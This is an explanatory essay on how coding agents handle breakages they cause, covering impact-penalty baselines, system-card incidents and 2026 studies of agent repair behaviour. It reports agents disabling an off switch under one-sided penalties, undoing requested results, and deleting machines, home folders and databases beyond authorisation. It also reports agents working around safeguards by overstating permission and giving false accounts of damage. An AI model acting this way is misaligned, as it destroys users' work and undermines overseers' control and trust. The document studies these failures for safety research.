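- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

### Five steps with one broken file

Suppose a task has five steps, and after each step the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every file that differs from the baseline. The agent breaks one file at step 1 and can either leave it broken or restore it at step 2.

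| Baseline and behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, leave it broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Inaction, restore it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, leave it broken | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, restore it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent saves 4 by repairing its mistake. The starting-state baseline gives the same totals as long as nobody else changes anything.

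The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent twice, once for breaking the file and again for repairing it. At step 2, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. The file is still broken in that state, so restoring it counts as a deviation from the baseline.

The agent's score combines the penalty with the task reward. If the reward depends on the invoices working, it may easily exceed the extra penalty of 1, and the agent will repair the file anyway. But designers add an impact measure to cover damage the reward leaves out, and under the stepwise penalty the agent scores lower if it repairs that damage. None of the experiments by Krakovna's group, or by the group that proposed the stepwise baseline, tested whether an agent would repair damage it had already done.

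### Undoing the result the user asked for

The stepwise baseline exists because the inaction baseline has the opposite fault, which is that it can reward an agent for undoing what the user asked for. Suppose the user asks for a monthly sales report and the agent creates it at step 1. Without the agent the report would not exist, so keeping it lowers the agent's score by 5, while deleting it at step 2 lowers the score by 1. If the agent receives its reward *r* when it creates the report, it ends with *r* − 5 by keeping the report and *r* − 1 by deleting it. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of deletion offsetting.

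One experiment used a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the inaction baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so the vase counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. On a scale from 0 for undesired behaviour to 1 for desired behaviour, agents with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with the inaction baseline and some of the measures of difference scored 0, because they took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt.

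Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) to prevent this. With this baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each effect once, when it causes the effect. The total penalty is then 1 if the agent keeps the sales report and 2 if it deletes it, so the agent has no reason to delete it.

These are the same totals as for the broken file. The penalty counts one differing file in both cases and does not distinguish a mistake from a result the user wanted. Any baseline therefore makes it worthwhile to undo both the mistake and the report, or neither.

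Only the reward can separate them, and its timing matters. If the agent receives *r* at the end, and only if the report still exists, keeping the report yields *r* − 5, deleting it yields −1, and never writing it yields 0, so creating and then deleting it is never the best plan. Coding agents are usually scored by tests run on the finished code, so offsetting is probably a smaller danger for them than for the agent with the vase. It could become a larger one if the score depended on an intermediate step, such as marking a bug report as resolved.

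### A colleague's edit at step 3

Suppose a colleague adds another file at step 3, for reasons of their own. At step 4, the agent can leave the colleague's file alone or erase it.

| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its own file broken and the colleague's file alone | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Restores its own file and leaves the colleague's alone | 4 | 1 | 2 |
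| Restores its own file and erases the colleague's | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent does best by deleting the colleague's file, since it didn't exist when the task began. The inaction baseline includes the file, because the colleague would have added it anyway. The agent then does best by repairing its own damage and touching nothing else, which is what the user would want.

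Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first result with a sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a belt to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two main measures of difference, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, because nobody can restore eaten sushi. These agents scored 0, worse than the 0.8 scored by agents with no penalty.

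The inaction baseline gives a good result only if the colleague acted independently of the agent. Suppose instead that the new file is a script the colleague wrote because of the agent's mistake, to turn the parser's numbers back into dates so the invoices can go out. Nobody would have written it without the agent, so the inaction baseline counts it as the agent's side effect, with a penalty of 3 if the agent leaves the file and 1 if the agent erases it at step 4. Turner and colleagues give this as a reason for the stepwise baseline, which allows for people responding to what an agent does.

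### Penalising only lost options

Counting files is crude, since a corrected spelling and a deleted customer list each count as one. Krakovna and colleagues measure lost options instead. Their relative reachability measure considers every state *s* the world could be in, and checks how much harder *s* is to reach from the present state than from the baseline:

*d* = average over all *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(present, *s*), 0).

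*R* is 1 if the agent can certainly reach *s*, and lower if it might fail. Designers can also make *R* lower when reaching *s* takes more steps. An older approach checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline itself. That approach gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no further reason to be careful.

Turner and colleagues measure how well the agent could still do at other goals. If *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the best score it could expect on goal *i* after a given action, the penalty is

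sum over all *i* of |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(action) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(doing nothing)|.

The other goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to deter side effects. An action that wrecks something tends to interfere with many goals, including the one the designers meant to specify. This measure counts both gains and losses, unlike relative reachability, whose "max" turns every gain into zero.

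Suppose the penalty in the five-step example applies only to a file that works in the baseline and is now broken or missing, so a new or repaired file adds no penalty.

| Choice | Baseline | Two-sided cost | One-sided cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent's broken file, or restore it | Inaction | 5 or 1 | 5 or 1 |
| | Stepwise | 1 or 2 | 1 or 1 |
| Keep the requested report, or delete it | Inaction | 5 or 1 | 0 or 0 |
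| | Stepwise | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Leave the colleague's file, or erase it | Starting state | 3 or 1 | 0 or 0 |
| | Inaction | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| | Stepwise | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The one-sided measure removes every perverse incentive in the table. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is no longer penalized for its repair, but it gains nothing from repairing either, so any incentive to repair has to come from the task reward. The agent also no longer gains from erasing the colleague's file under the starting-state baseline, though nothing stops it from doing so.

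This works so well partly because the report and the colleague's file are additions. If the user had asked the agent to delete an obsolete file, the one-sided inaction penalty would again be 5 if the agent did as asked and 1 if it put the file back. If the colleague had deleted a file, the starting-state penalty would again favour reversing the deletion. Eating sushi is a loss, like deleting a file, and one-sided measures did no better than two-sided ones in the restaurant.

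Turner and colleagues raise a more serious objection. An agent about to be switched off has almost no options left, so preventing the shutdown increases its options, and a one-sided penalty does not penalize increases. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the inaction baseline, agents with one-sided versions of the two main measures disabled their off switch, while agents with two-sided versions left it alone. A coding agent that raises its own time limit, or grants itself wider permissions to make a faulty change work, also gains options, and a one-sided penalty would not penalize it for doing so.

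Two-sided penalties make useful work harder because they penalize improvements as well as damage. In Turner and colleagues' set-up, finishing the task ends the run and any chance of pursuing the other goals, so it incurs the largest possible penalty. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the agent never finishes the task.

### Attempts to fix the baselines

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent schedules a job at step 1 that deletes a file at step 4. At step 1, the files are the same as if the agent had done nothing. By step 4, the deletion will happen whether or not the agent acts, so it is part of the baseline and the agent receives no penalty. Turner and colleagues found the same problem with the off switch. With the settings they used, the penalty for disabling it one step early is 1, but it would be 250 if the baseline were being switched off.

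Both groups respond by predicting what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more, and comparing this with what would happen if it did nothing from that step on. This penalizes the scheduled deletion at step 1. Repairs are still penalized, however, because a future with a restored file also differs from a future with a broken one. The method also requires a good prediction of what the rest of the world will do, which Krakovna and colleagues got from a perfect simulator. They say their exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of possible states.

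Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then counts as harmless, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if stopping halfway through a database conversion would make every invoice unreadable, an action that ruins the invoices in some other way also counts as harmless. A better default for the driver would be to keep following the road, but designers would have to define such a default separately for each kind of task.

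Another possible remedy is to penalize only what nobody can reverse. Krakovna and colleagues' one-sided measure does this if it ignores how many steps a return would take. With the inaction baseline, this version avoided offsetting because the agent could always put the vase back. For a coding agent, though, it would penalize almost nothing in Git, where almost everything can be reversed. The penalty for the broken parser would be 0 whether the agent restored it or left it broken.

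*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty and adjusts its weight while the agent works, in a way that limits how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This makes the weight easier to choose, but no weight gives repair the lower penalty. With a weight of *λ*, the penalty under the stepwise baseline is *λ* for leaving the broken file and 2*λ* for restoring it. The method also accepts other ways of scoring an action, so designers could write one that exempts repairs, but they would first have to define a repair.

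For coding agents, it may be enough to penalize the agent's footprint once, at the end of the task. Leaving the broken file would incur a penalty of 1 and restoring it would incur none, no matter when the agent did so. The sales report would also incur a penalty of 1, so its reward would have to be greater than 1 and depend on the report still being there. This removes both faults from the five-step example, but it keeps the inaction baseline's problem with colleagues who react to the agent. Somebody also has to work out what the workspace would have looked like without the agent.

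### Clean-up that destroyed other people's work

An agent that cleans up after itself relies on some idea of what was there before, even if nobody has defined it formally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on how the model was tested and what the tests found, includes a case in which that idea was wrong. A user at OpenAI had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers that run on larger ones), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project's code. It later acknowledged that machine 6 may have held uncommitted work, and it stopped after the user objected.

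Sol treated the user's permission to delete three named machines as permission to delete any three machines. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. In simulations based on how OpenAI's staff use the models, Sol took actions of the second-highest severity more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rate was low. This level covers actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.

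OpenAI also tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting changes that testers deliberately placed in the way, and it now trains them to do this.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of the tests, Sol overwrote somebody's changes in about one test in six. That can't be the rate in ordinary work, because the tests put the changes where a careless agent would overwrite them. The small drop from GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret, since OpenAI tested earlier models with extra instructions to be careful but relied on training for GPT-5.6. The right-hand column, which may matter more to a user, shows that even the best models did the whole job and left other people's edits intact in fewer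 than half of the tests.

After the release, some users lost their own files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI confirmed a handful of cases in which the model ran with full access to the computer and no sandbox. The model tried to change the setting that names the user's home folder so that it could use a temporary folder, and accidentally wiped the real home folder. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake". The deletion was presumably meant only for the agent's own temporary files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes another user's screenshot, in which the agent wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and emptied a database. Such tests often clear the tables so that every run begins from the same state, which is safe only if the database contains only test data. By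 running them, the agent in effect restored a starting state that was never the user's.

Newer models seem to take destructive actions less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, though its tests covered web browsing and office work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, where Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the next model, Mythos 5, still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively.

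Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the September model that preceded the current one, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models but is more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Anthropic also caught it working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Overstating an authorisation is close to what Sol did with the three machines, though the figure doesn't measure destructive clean-up.

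### Restoring only the agent's own changes

For an agent in a shared workspace, "revert" therefore has to mean removing only the agent's own faulty changes. The target is the inaction baseline applied to the mistake alone. This keeps everything the user asked for and everything other people have done in the meantime, including work they did in response to the mistake. An agent that literally follows an instruction to "put everything back as it was" will restore the starting state and erase the work colleagues have done since.

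To undo only its own changes, an agent has to know which ones they are, and the files don't record that. Git records an author for each commit but not for uncommitted edits, so its list of changes since the last commit mixes the agent's edits with the user's. Suppose the agent changed line 10 of the invoice code and the user, working in the same folder, changed line 40. The quickest way to undo the agent's edit is to have Git restore the whole file from the last commit, but that also erases the user's edit, and Git has no copy of it. Reversing only the change to line 10 would keep the user's edit.

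A log of the agent's edits helps, as an undo stack does, but it leaves out changes the agent makes indirectly. A command that installs a package may rewrite a list of dependencies, and a formatting tool may reformat fifty files that the user was halfway through changing. If several agents are working under the same user's account, the computer records all their files as belonging to that user. The agent's memory of its actions is also unreliable in a long task, because its program may have shortened the context to save space.

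Giving each agent its own worktree avoids most of these problems for code, since the agent probably made any change there. It doesn't help with a shared database, running program or cloud account. Ownership also still matters for the worktrees themselves, because an agent has to know which ones it may remove.

When an agent can't tell whether a file is its own, wrongly deleting it does much more harm than wrongly leaving it. Suppose that leaving a stray file of its own wastes one minute of someone's time, and that deleting another person's uncommitted work wastes two hours. If *q* is the probability that the file is the agent's, leaving it wastes *q* minutes on average and deleting it wastes 120 × (1 − *q*) minutes. Deleting is better only if *q* is above 120/121, or about 99.2%. An agent that is only fairly sure the file is its own should leave it and mention it in its report.

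Some changes can't be separated even with a perfect log. If the agent and the user have both rewritten line 10, no version of the line contains the user's edit without the agent's. Restoring the old parser will also break the colleague's conversion script, and the colleague should decide what happens to that script.

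## What coding agents do after their own errors

An agent may know exactly which lines it wrote, have a saved copy of the old ones, and still choose not to restore them. Several studies from 2026 bear on how often this happens. But before an agent can choose a repair, it has to notice that something is wrong and connect the failure to its own change, and much of the evidence is about agents that fail to do one or the other.

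### Building on errors nobody has reported

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on SWE-Maintain, their benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the code the project's developers had written for the earlier tasks and once from its own. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference between the two runs is the effect of building on the agent's own code instead of the developers'. Agents never saw the tests, and each task began in a new session, so they didn't remember writing the earlier code.

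Five agent systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 of these comparisons. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The gap grew to 14 points when the researchers counted a task as solved only if the tests for earlier tasks also passed.

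| Tests for earlier tasks, run on the agent's own code | Comparisons | Solved from developers' code | Solved from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Total | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

In about two thirds of the comparisons, the agent inherited code that already failed earlier tests, and it almost never fixed those failures. Part of the difference in the first row is automatic, because an inherited failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often in these cases. When all the earlier tests passed, the agent's own code was as good a starting point as the developers' code.

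One of the projects reads diffs, which are text files listing the changes between two versions of a program. The first task was to add a function that accepts a diff as text. The developers wrapped the text so that the program could read it like an open file. The agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, instead split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, so the code failed the hidden tests. The second task was to make another part of the program accept text as well. The agent wrapped the text and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier line-splitting method and failed for the same reason.

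The agent had no failing test and no memory of the first task, so although this looks like extension, it had no reason to think there was anything to revert. Many of the inherited failures are also not strictly self-caused breakages, because the feature had never worked. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. The study is therefore good evidence that agents build on errors they haven't noticed, but it doesn't show that they prefer building on errors to reverting them.

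Agents do the same over longer sequences. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 sequences of 20 requests, again with hidden tests and a new conversation for each request. On average, the agents finished 51% of the sequences with every test passing. They failed requests about twice as often when they started from broken code, and eventually got only 14% to 33% of the failed tests to pass, depending on the model.

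Some of these failures were breakages the agents caused themselves. In 23% to 43% of attempts, the agent broke a passing test while working on a later request, usually a test of its own earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, had the lowest rate. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed the mistake. They were also poor at finding mistakes by reading code. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished work was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Instructing agents to revert their mistakes would do little about errors they don't notice.

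### Repairs after a warning

Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling agents that a request had failed verification, without any details, and giving them one chance to repair their work. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of the failures, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. Telling agents only that verification had failed, after every failed request, raised the average share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%.

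The repairs also increased the share of sequences in which a passing test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points. This fits the engineers' warning about hurried fixes, although the cause here is probably not time pressure but a lack of information, since the agent had been given no details beyond the fact that something was wrong.

In this experiment, the agent knows that its latest work is at fault, but reverting it would rarely count as a success. The hidden tests check for the requested behaviour, so an agent that restored the old code would usually fail them again. Reverting could fix only tests that had passed before the request. The experiment therefore measures well how agents correct their work after a warning, but it gives little evidence about whether they would have preferred to revert it.

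### Correct code that agents break later

An agent can also damage its own correct work within a single task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of each run and later ran the benchmark's tests on every version. Agents often had a correct version well before they stopped. In successful runs with the two models the researchers studied most closely, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. Agents spent most of those steps checking their work but sometimes changed the code again.

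| Model and benchmark | Stayed correct | Broke and recovered | Ended broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, SWE-bench Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

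The percentages are shares of the runs that reached a correct version at some point, and between 1% and 8% of those runs ended with a broken one. Across the rows, roughly 56% to 81% of the runs that broke a correct version recovered. Some of the breaks were probably not mistakes, since an agent that renames a function and then updates its callers one by one will fail the tests until it has finished.

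These agents could not see the benchmark's tests either, so an agent that ended a run with broken code didn't necessarily decide against reverting. In the runs that recovered, the agent could have restored the earlier version or written a different one that also worked, and the figures don't distinguish between the two. The researchers saved every version, so they could check whether the recovered code is identical to the first correct version.

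*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 runs in which the agent had edited the right functions but still submitted a wrong fix. In 39.7% of them, the agent had reached the right code and then abandoned or broken its own progress. This figure combines two patterns. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final version. In another 97, the agent made an edit that had more than half its text in common with the developers' fix, then later overwrote or corrupted it.

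Only five of the 97 runs had contained the developers' exact fix, and another 25 had come close. When the researchers submitted the saved versions from those five runs, all passed the tests. Restoring a checkpoint can therefore rescue a run, but the researchers found the five by comparing them with the developers' fix, which an agent doesn't have while it is working. They suggest keeping any edit that passes the project's existing tests. This would help in some cases, though a wrong fix can pass those tests too.

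Kim and colleagues' results suggest that agents don't simply keep whatever they wrote first. In the 266 runs, the agent repeatedly abandoned its own edits, although the classification doesn't show whether it restored the old code each time or wrote over it. In the other 97, the agent replaced its work with something worse. Routinely reverting would not have helped these agents much unless they could also tell which earlier version was good.

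The study used GPT-5 and several Qwen models, all older than today's best, and a single agent program for this part. It assigned the categories using simple rules about edits and overlapping text. A second researcher independently labelled 100 of the failures and agreed on the main categories in 90% of them. The pattern was also the most common one on a second benchmark that included Java and JavaScript, at 32.3%.

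### What successful runs leave behind

If agents usually worked around their failed attempts instead of removing them, their finished patches should contain a lot of leftovers. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for leftovers in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. Their method has four steps:

1. Replay the run and record which step last wrote each line.
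2. Divide the final patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
3. Remove one unit at a time and run the tests. If they still pass, the unit is unneeded.
4. Label the step that wrote the unit as debugging, fixing, revising a fix or cleaning up.

In the 6,728 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from Python projects, the researchers found 3,987 unneeded units of code. Agents added 83% of these while writing what they presented as the solution, 11% during revisions, and only 3.9% (154 units) while debugging, which here includes reproducing the fault and trying out a change to see what happens. Code from a revision was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from a first fix, at 29% compared with 25%.

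Before their main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered a prediction that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. They would count the prediction as supported if the share was at least 40% and drop it if the share was below 15%. Debugging steps produced 25.7% of all unneeded edits, which is between the two thresholds. But nearly all of these edits were tests that the agent had written before the fix and that a reviewer might want to keep, so the researchers changed the measure to code alone. That share is 3.9%, or 14.8% if revisions also count as debugging, and both figures are below the lower threshold.

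Agents' patches are also larger than developers', but this is weaker evidence that agents build on their bad changes than it seems. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but most of the extra edits on this benchmark were tests and documentation. About 11% of the code units in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. Agents had the larger share of unneeded units under a stricter check, which also counts a unit as needed if removing it changes the program's behaviour in the same way that departing from the developers' fix does.

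The study suggests that agents which succeed don't leave many failed experiments in the code. It can't show whether they reverted those experiments or never put them in the program, because an edit that the agent has completely removed leaves no trace. There is some direct evidence of undoing, however. In 2,939 runs, the agent changed something after its own tests had first passed and still ended with a working patch. In 1,259 of these runs, the later edits cancelled out. Many of these edits were probably temporary scripts or logging lines.

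The method also can hardly detect extension. If an agent rewrites the date parser's three callers to fit its mistake and the tests cover all three, removing any one of the four edits makes a test fail, so the method counts all four as needed. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that removing units one at a time can mislead when edits depend on each other. They also studied only successful runs, and an agent that kept building on a bad change might well have failed. Another language model labelled the steps, and a second model agreed with 84.4% of its labels.

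### Recovering without going back

*TraceML* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether agents return to an earlier state. It follows agents that develop machine-learning models, where each version of the program receives a score. A run recovers from a setback if its score falls below its own best and then climbs back. It revisits a solution if a new version is more like some earlier version than like the one just before it, and the agent tried something dissimilar in between. OpenAI's Codex recovered from 89% of its setbacks. Agents in general recovered at least as often as people did, but they almost never revisited an earlier solution.

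Of these studies, this one points most directly towards fixing forward. But a lower score may come from a reasonable experiment that didn't work out rather than from an error. The definition of a revisit can also miss small reverts. If an agent changes one setting, sees the score fall and changes the setting back, the reversal may not count because the run never reached anything dissimilar in between. The finding is therefore about whole approaches, and an agent could revert many single edits without affecting it.

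Returning to an earlier step matters most when the cause of a failure lies several steps before its first symptom. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a system that installs the software a project needs in stages, and that can either repair the current stage or return to an earlier one. Most faults needed only a local repair. Rollback was rarer but crucial when an earlier stage had caused the fault. In one installation, versions of the system that could repair only single commands tended to treat an error in the fifth stage without fixing the faulty dependency from the third. A version that could only rewrite the whole script risked breaking the stages that already worked.

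### Damage the agent can see and undo

Agents seem to revert more readily when they can see the damage and easily undo it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files were created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS holds back all changes until the user accepts them.

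The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. For example, the user asks the agent to run a formatter that also deletes documentation. In some tasks the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script, while in others the command was a compiled program whose source code was missing. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, had no instructions to look for damage. With YoloFS, it noticed and reverted the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user before running the command in the other.

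In the formatter task, the agent saw that two source files had changed and two documents had disappeared. It looked into the changes and reverted them before reading the script and concluding that it was destructive. Google likewise recommends that its engineers mitigate a problem before fully diagnosing it.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.
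- An installation script replaced two settings files with default values, which the agent judged to be safe and expected.
- A program for repairing settings reset two files, and the agent read both and decided that the new contents were the repair.

In each case the damage resembled what the user had asked for. The agent could have reverted it with the same tool it used in the other tasks, but it had no reason to think anything was wrong. Because YoloFS was still holding the changes back, the user could have rejected them.

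These results suggest that agents will often revert harm they recognise, but the experiment made reverting unusually attractive. Somebody else's script did the damage, so the agent gave up none of its own work by reverting. A task counted as passed if no damage remained, even if the agent hadn't finished the job. The researchers also introduced the list of changes at the same time as the means of undoing them, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. They tested YoloFS with only one agent and one model, on projects of 10 to 41 lines.

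Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the 152 where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the damage and apologised but couldn't undo it, and 11% gave a false account. People rarely report damage that an agent has quietly repaired, so the reports are poor evidence of how often agents succeed in reverting it.

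Recognising a problem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will deal with it. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied runs in which an agent states a problem in its reasoning and then goes ahead without resolving it. One agent had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others, knowing that nothing influences the variable U. Its analysis showed two variables influencing U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, but it then reversed the direction of both influences without asking why the analysis had gone wrong, and the run failed.

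Claude read the records of 44 runs and flagged this behaviour in 16. Of those 16, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. With a second model, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Counting words such as "however" and "but" predicted failure almost as well as Claude's flags did. Pandya and colleagues don't claim that the flags identify the behaviour correctly. Difficult tasks may also produce both more contradictions and more failures.

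The study still shows that an agent can describe a fault and then remove only its visible sign, much as an agent might edit a failing test. The agents in ImpasseBench similarly kept working long after they had enough evidence to stop, though they had not caused the obstacles. In both experiments, the agent often had no earlier working state to restore.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures what an agent does about a breakage like the date parser's, which it knows it caused and can easily undo. The missing measurement is the share of such breakages that agents revert, correct, extend or hand back. A breakage belongs in the count if it meets three conditions:

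1. The agent caused it. A test passed before the agent's change and fails after it, and removing only that change makes the test pass again.
2. The agent knows that it caused it. The run's record contains the failure, and either the agent attributes it to its own change or somebody has told it so.
3. The agent can restore the earlier state with the tools and permissions it has, without destroying anyone else's work.

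If the agent reverts *n* of the *N* breakages that meet these conditions, the revert share is *n*/*N*. The other shares have the same denominator. A fifth outcome is needed because some agents will do nothing.

| Outcome | What the files and the agent's messages show |
|---|---|
| Revert | Whatever the faulty edit altered matches its earlier version |
| Correction | The agent has edited the faulty change and nothing around it |
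| Extension | The faulty change remains, and callers, tests, data, settings or limits have changed to fit it |
| Handoff | The agent has stopped and reported the failure without repairing it |
| No response | The failure remains, and the agent has neither repaired nor reported it |

The measured revert rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents break something in 300 of 1,000 runs. They recognise 120 of the breakages as their own, can restore the earlier state in 100 of those cases, and revert 40. The revert rate is 40% of the cases where agents recognised the breakage and could undo it, but 13% of all breakages and 4% of all runs. The two lower figures could make agents look unwilling to revert when their main problem is that they often don't recognise breakages as their own.

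An agent may also try two corrections and then revert. Researchers who record only the final state would count this run as a revert and miss the attempted corrections, so they should record the agent's first response as well.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tracks three kinds of revert: the undo command in the agent's editor, Git commands that restore particular files, and Git commands that reset every edited file. It excludes cases where an agent temporarily sets its changes aside to run the tests without them. Searching for commands would miss an agent that retypes the old code by hand, so researchers should compare the files too. They should also check what else a revert removed.

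Jiang and colleagues built tasks that could be a starting point for studying whether agents revert their errors or build on them. Each task takes a patch in which an agent broke passing tests, and gives a repairing agent the faulty version and the commit history that led to it. The researchers measure how far the repair succeeded, but not whether the agent reverted a commit or wrote new code. Classifying the repairs would be a fairly small addition. The repairing agent would also have to be the one that wrote the patch, with its original context. Otherwise, the test would measure how agents treat code they have inherited.

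The scoring also has to allow for a revert. Researchers could let the agent continue after reverting, or accept a working program with an honest report as a valid result.

Knowing exactly how often agents choose each response would not show whether they chose well. To test that, researchers could save each run when the agent recognises the breakage, then resume it several times, requiring a different response each time. Zhuang and colleagues did something similar when they restarted stuck runs with and without the ability to rewind. Researchers would then compare how often each response ends with all tests passing, how long the task takes, and how many files differ at the end.

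## Why people persist with failing decisions

Engineers who fix forward usually give technical reasons, such as data the old version can't read, but Torvalds suspects that some developers are too attached to their own changes. Psychologists have studied a similar tendency for fifty years. They call it escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. Researchers have recently looked for it in language models too. The findings of the best-known experiments on people are less reliable than their fame suggests, and some persistence that looks stubborn turns out to be sensible.

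### Staw's two divisions

In 1976 Barry Staw published an experiment in which business students made investment decisions for an imaginary company. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated it using Staw's text. It has four steps:

1. The participant reads that the company's income is falling and that its directors will put an extra $10 million into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products.
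2. Some participants choose the division themselves. Others read that somebody else chose it.
3. The participant sees the next five years of results. In one version, the chosen division starts to make a profit and the other keeps losing money. In the other version, the chosen division is the one that keeps losing money.
4. The participant divides another $20 million between the divisions in any way they like.

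Staw found that people gave far more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. That can't be good management, because who made the first decision doesn't affect where the next $20 million will do the most good.

Two simpler explanations don't fit this pattern. If people gave money to a failing division because it needed help, they would do so whoever had chosen it. If they just liked their own choices, they would favour their successes as much as their failures. The evidence for escalation is therefore a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

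(own choice failed − another's choice failed) − (own choice succeeded − another's choice succeeded).

Each term is the average amount of money given to the chosen division. The result is positive if responsibility raises spending more after a failure than after a success. Staw's explanation was self-justification, in which people put more money in because stopping would mean admitting they had chosen badly.

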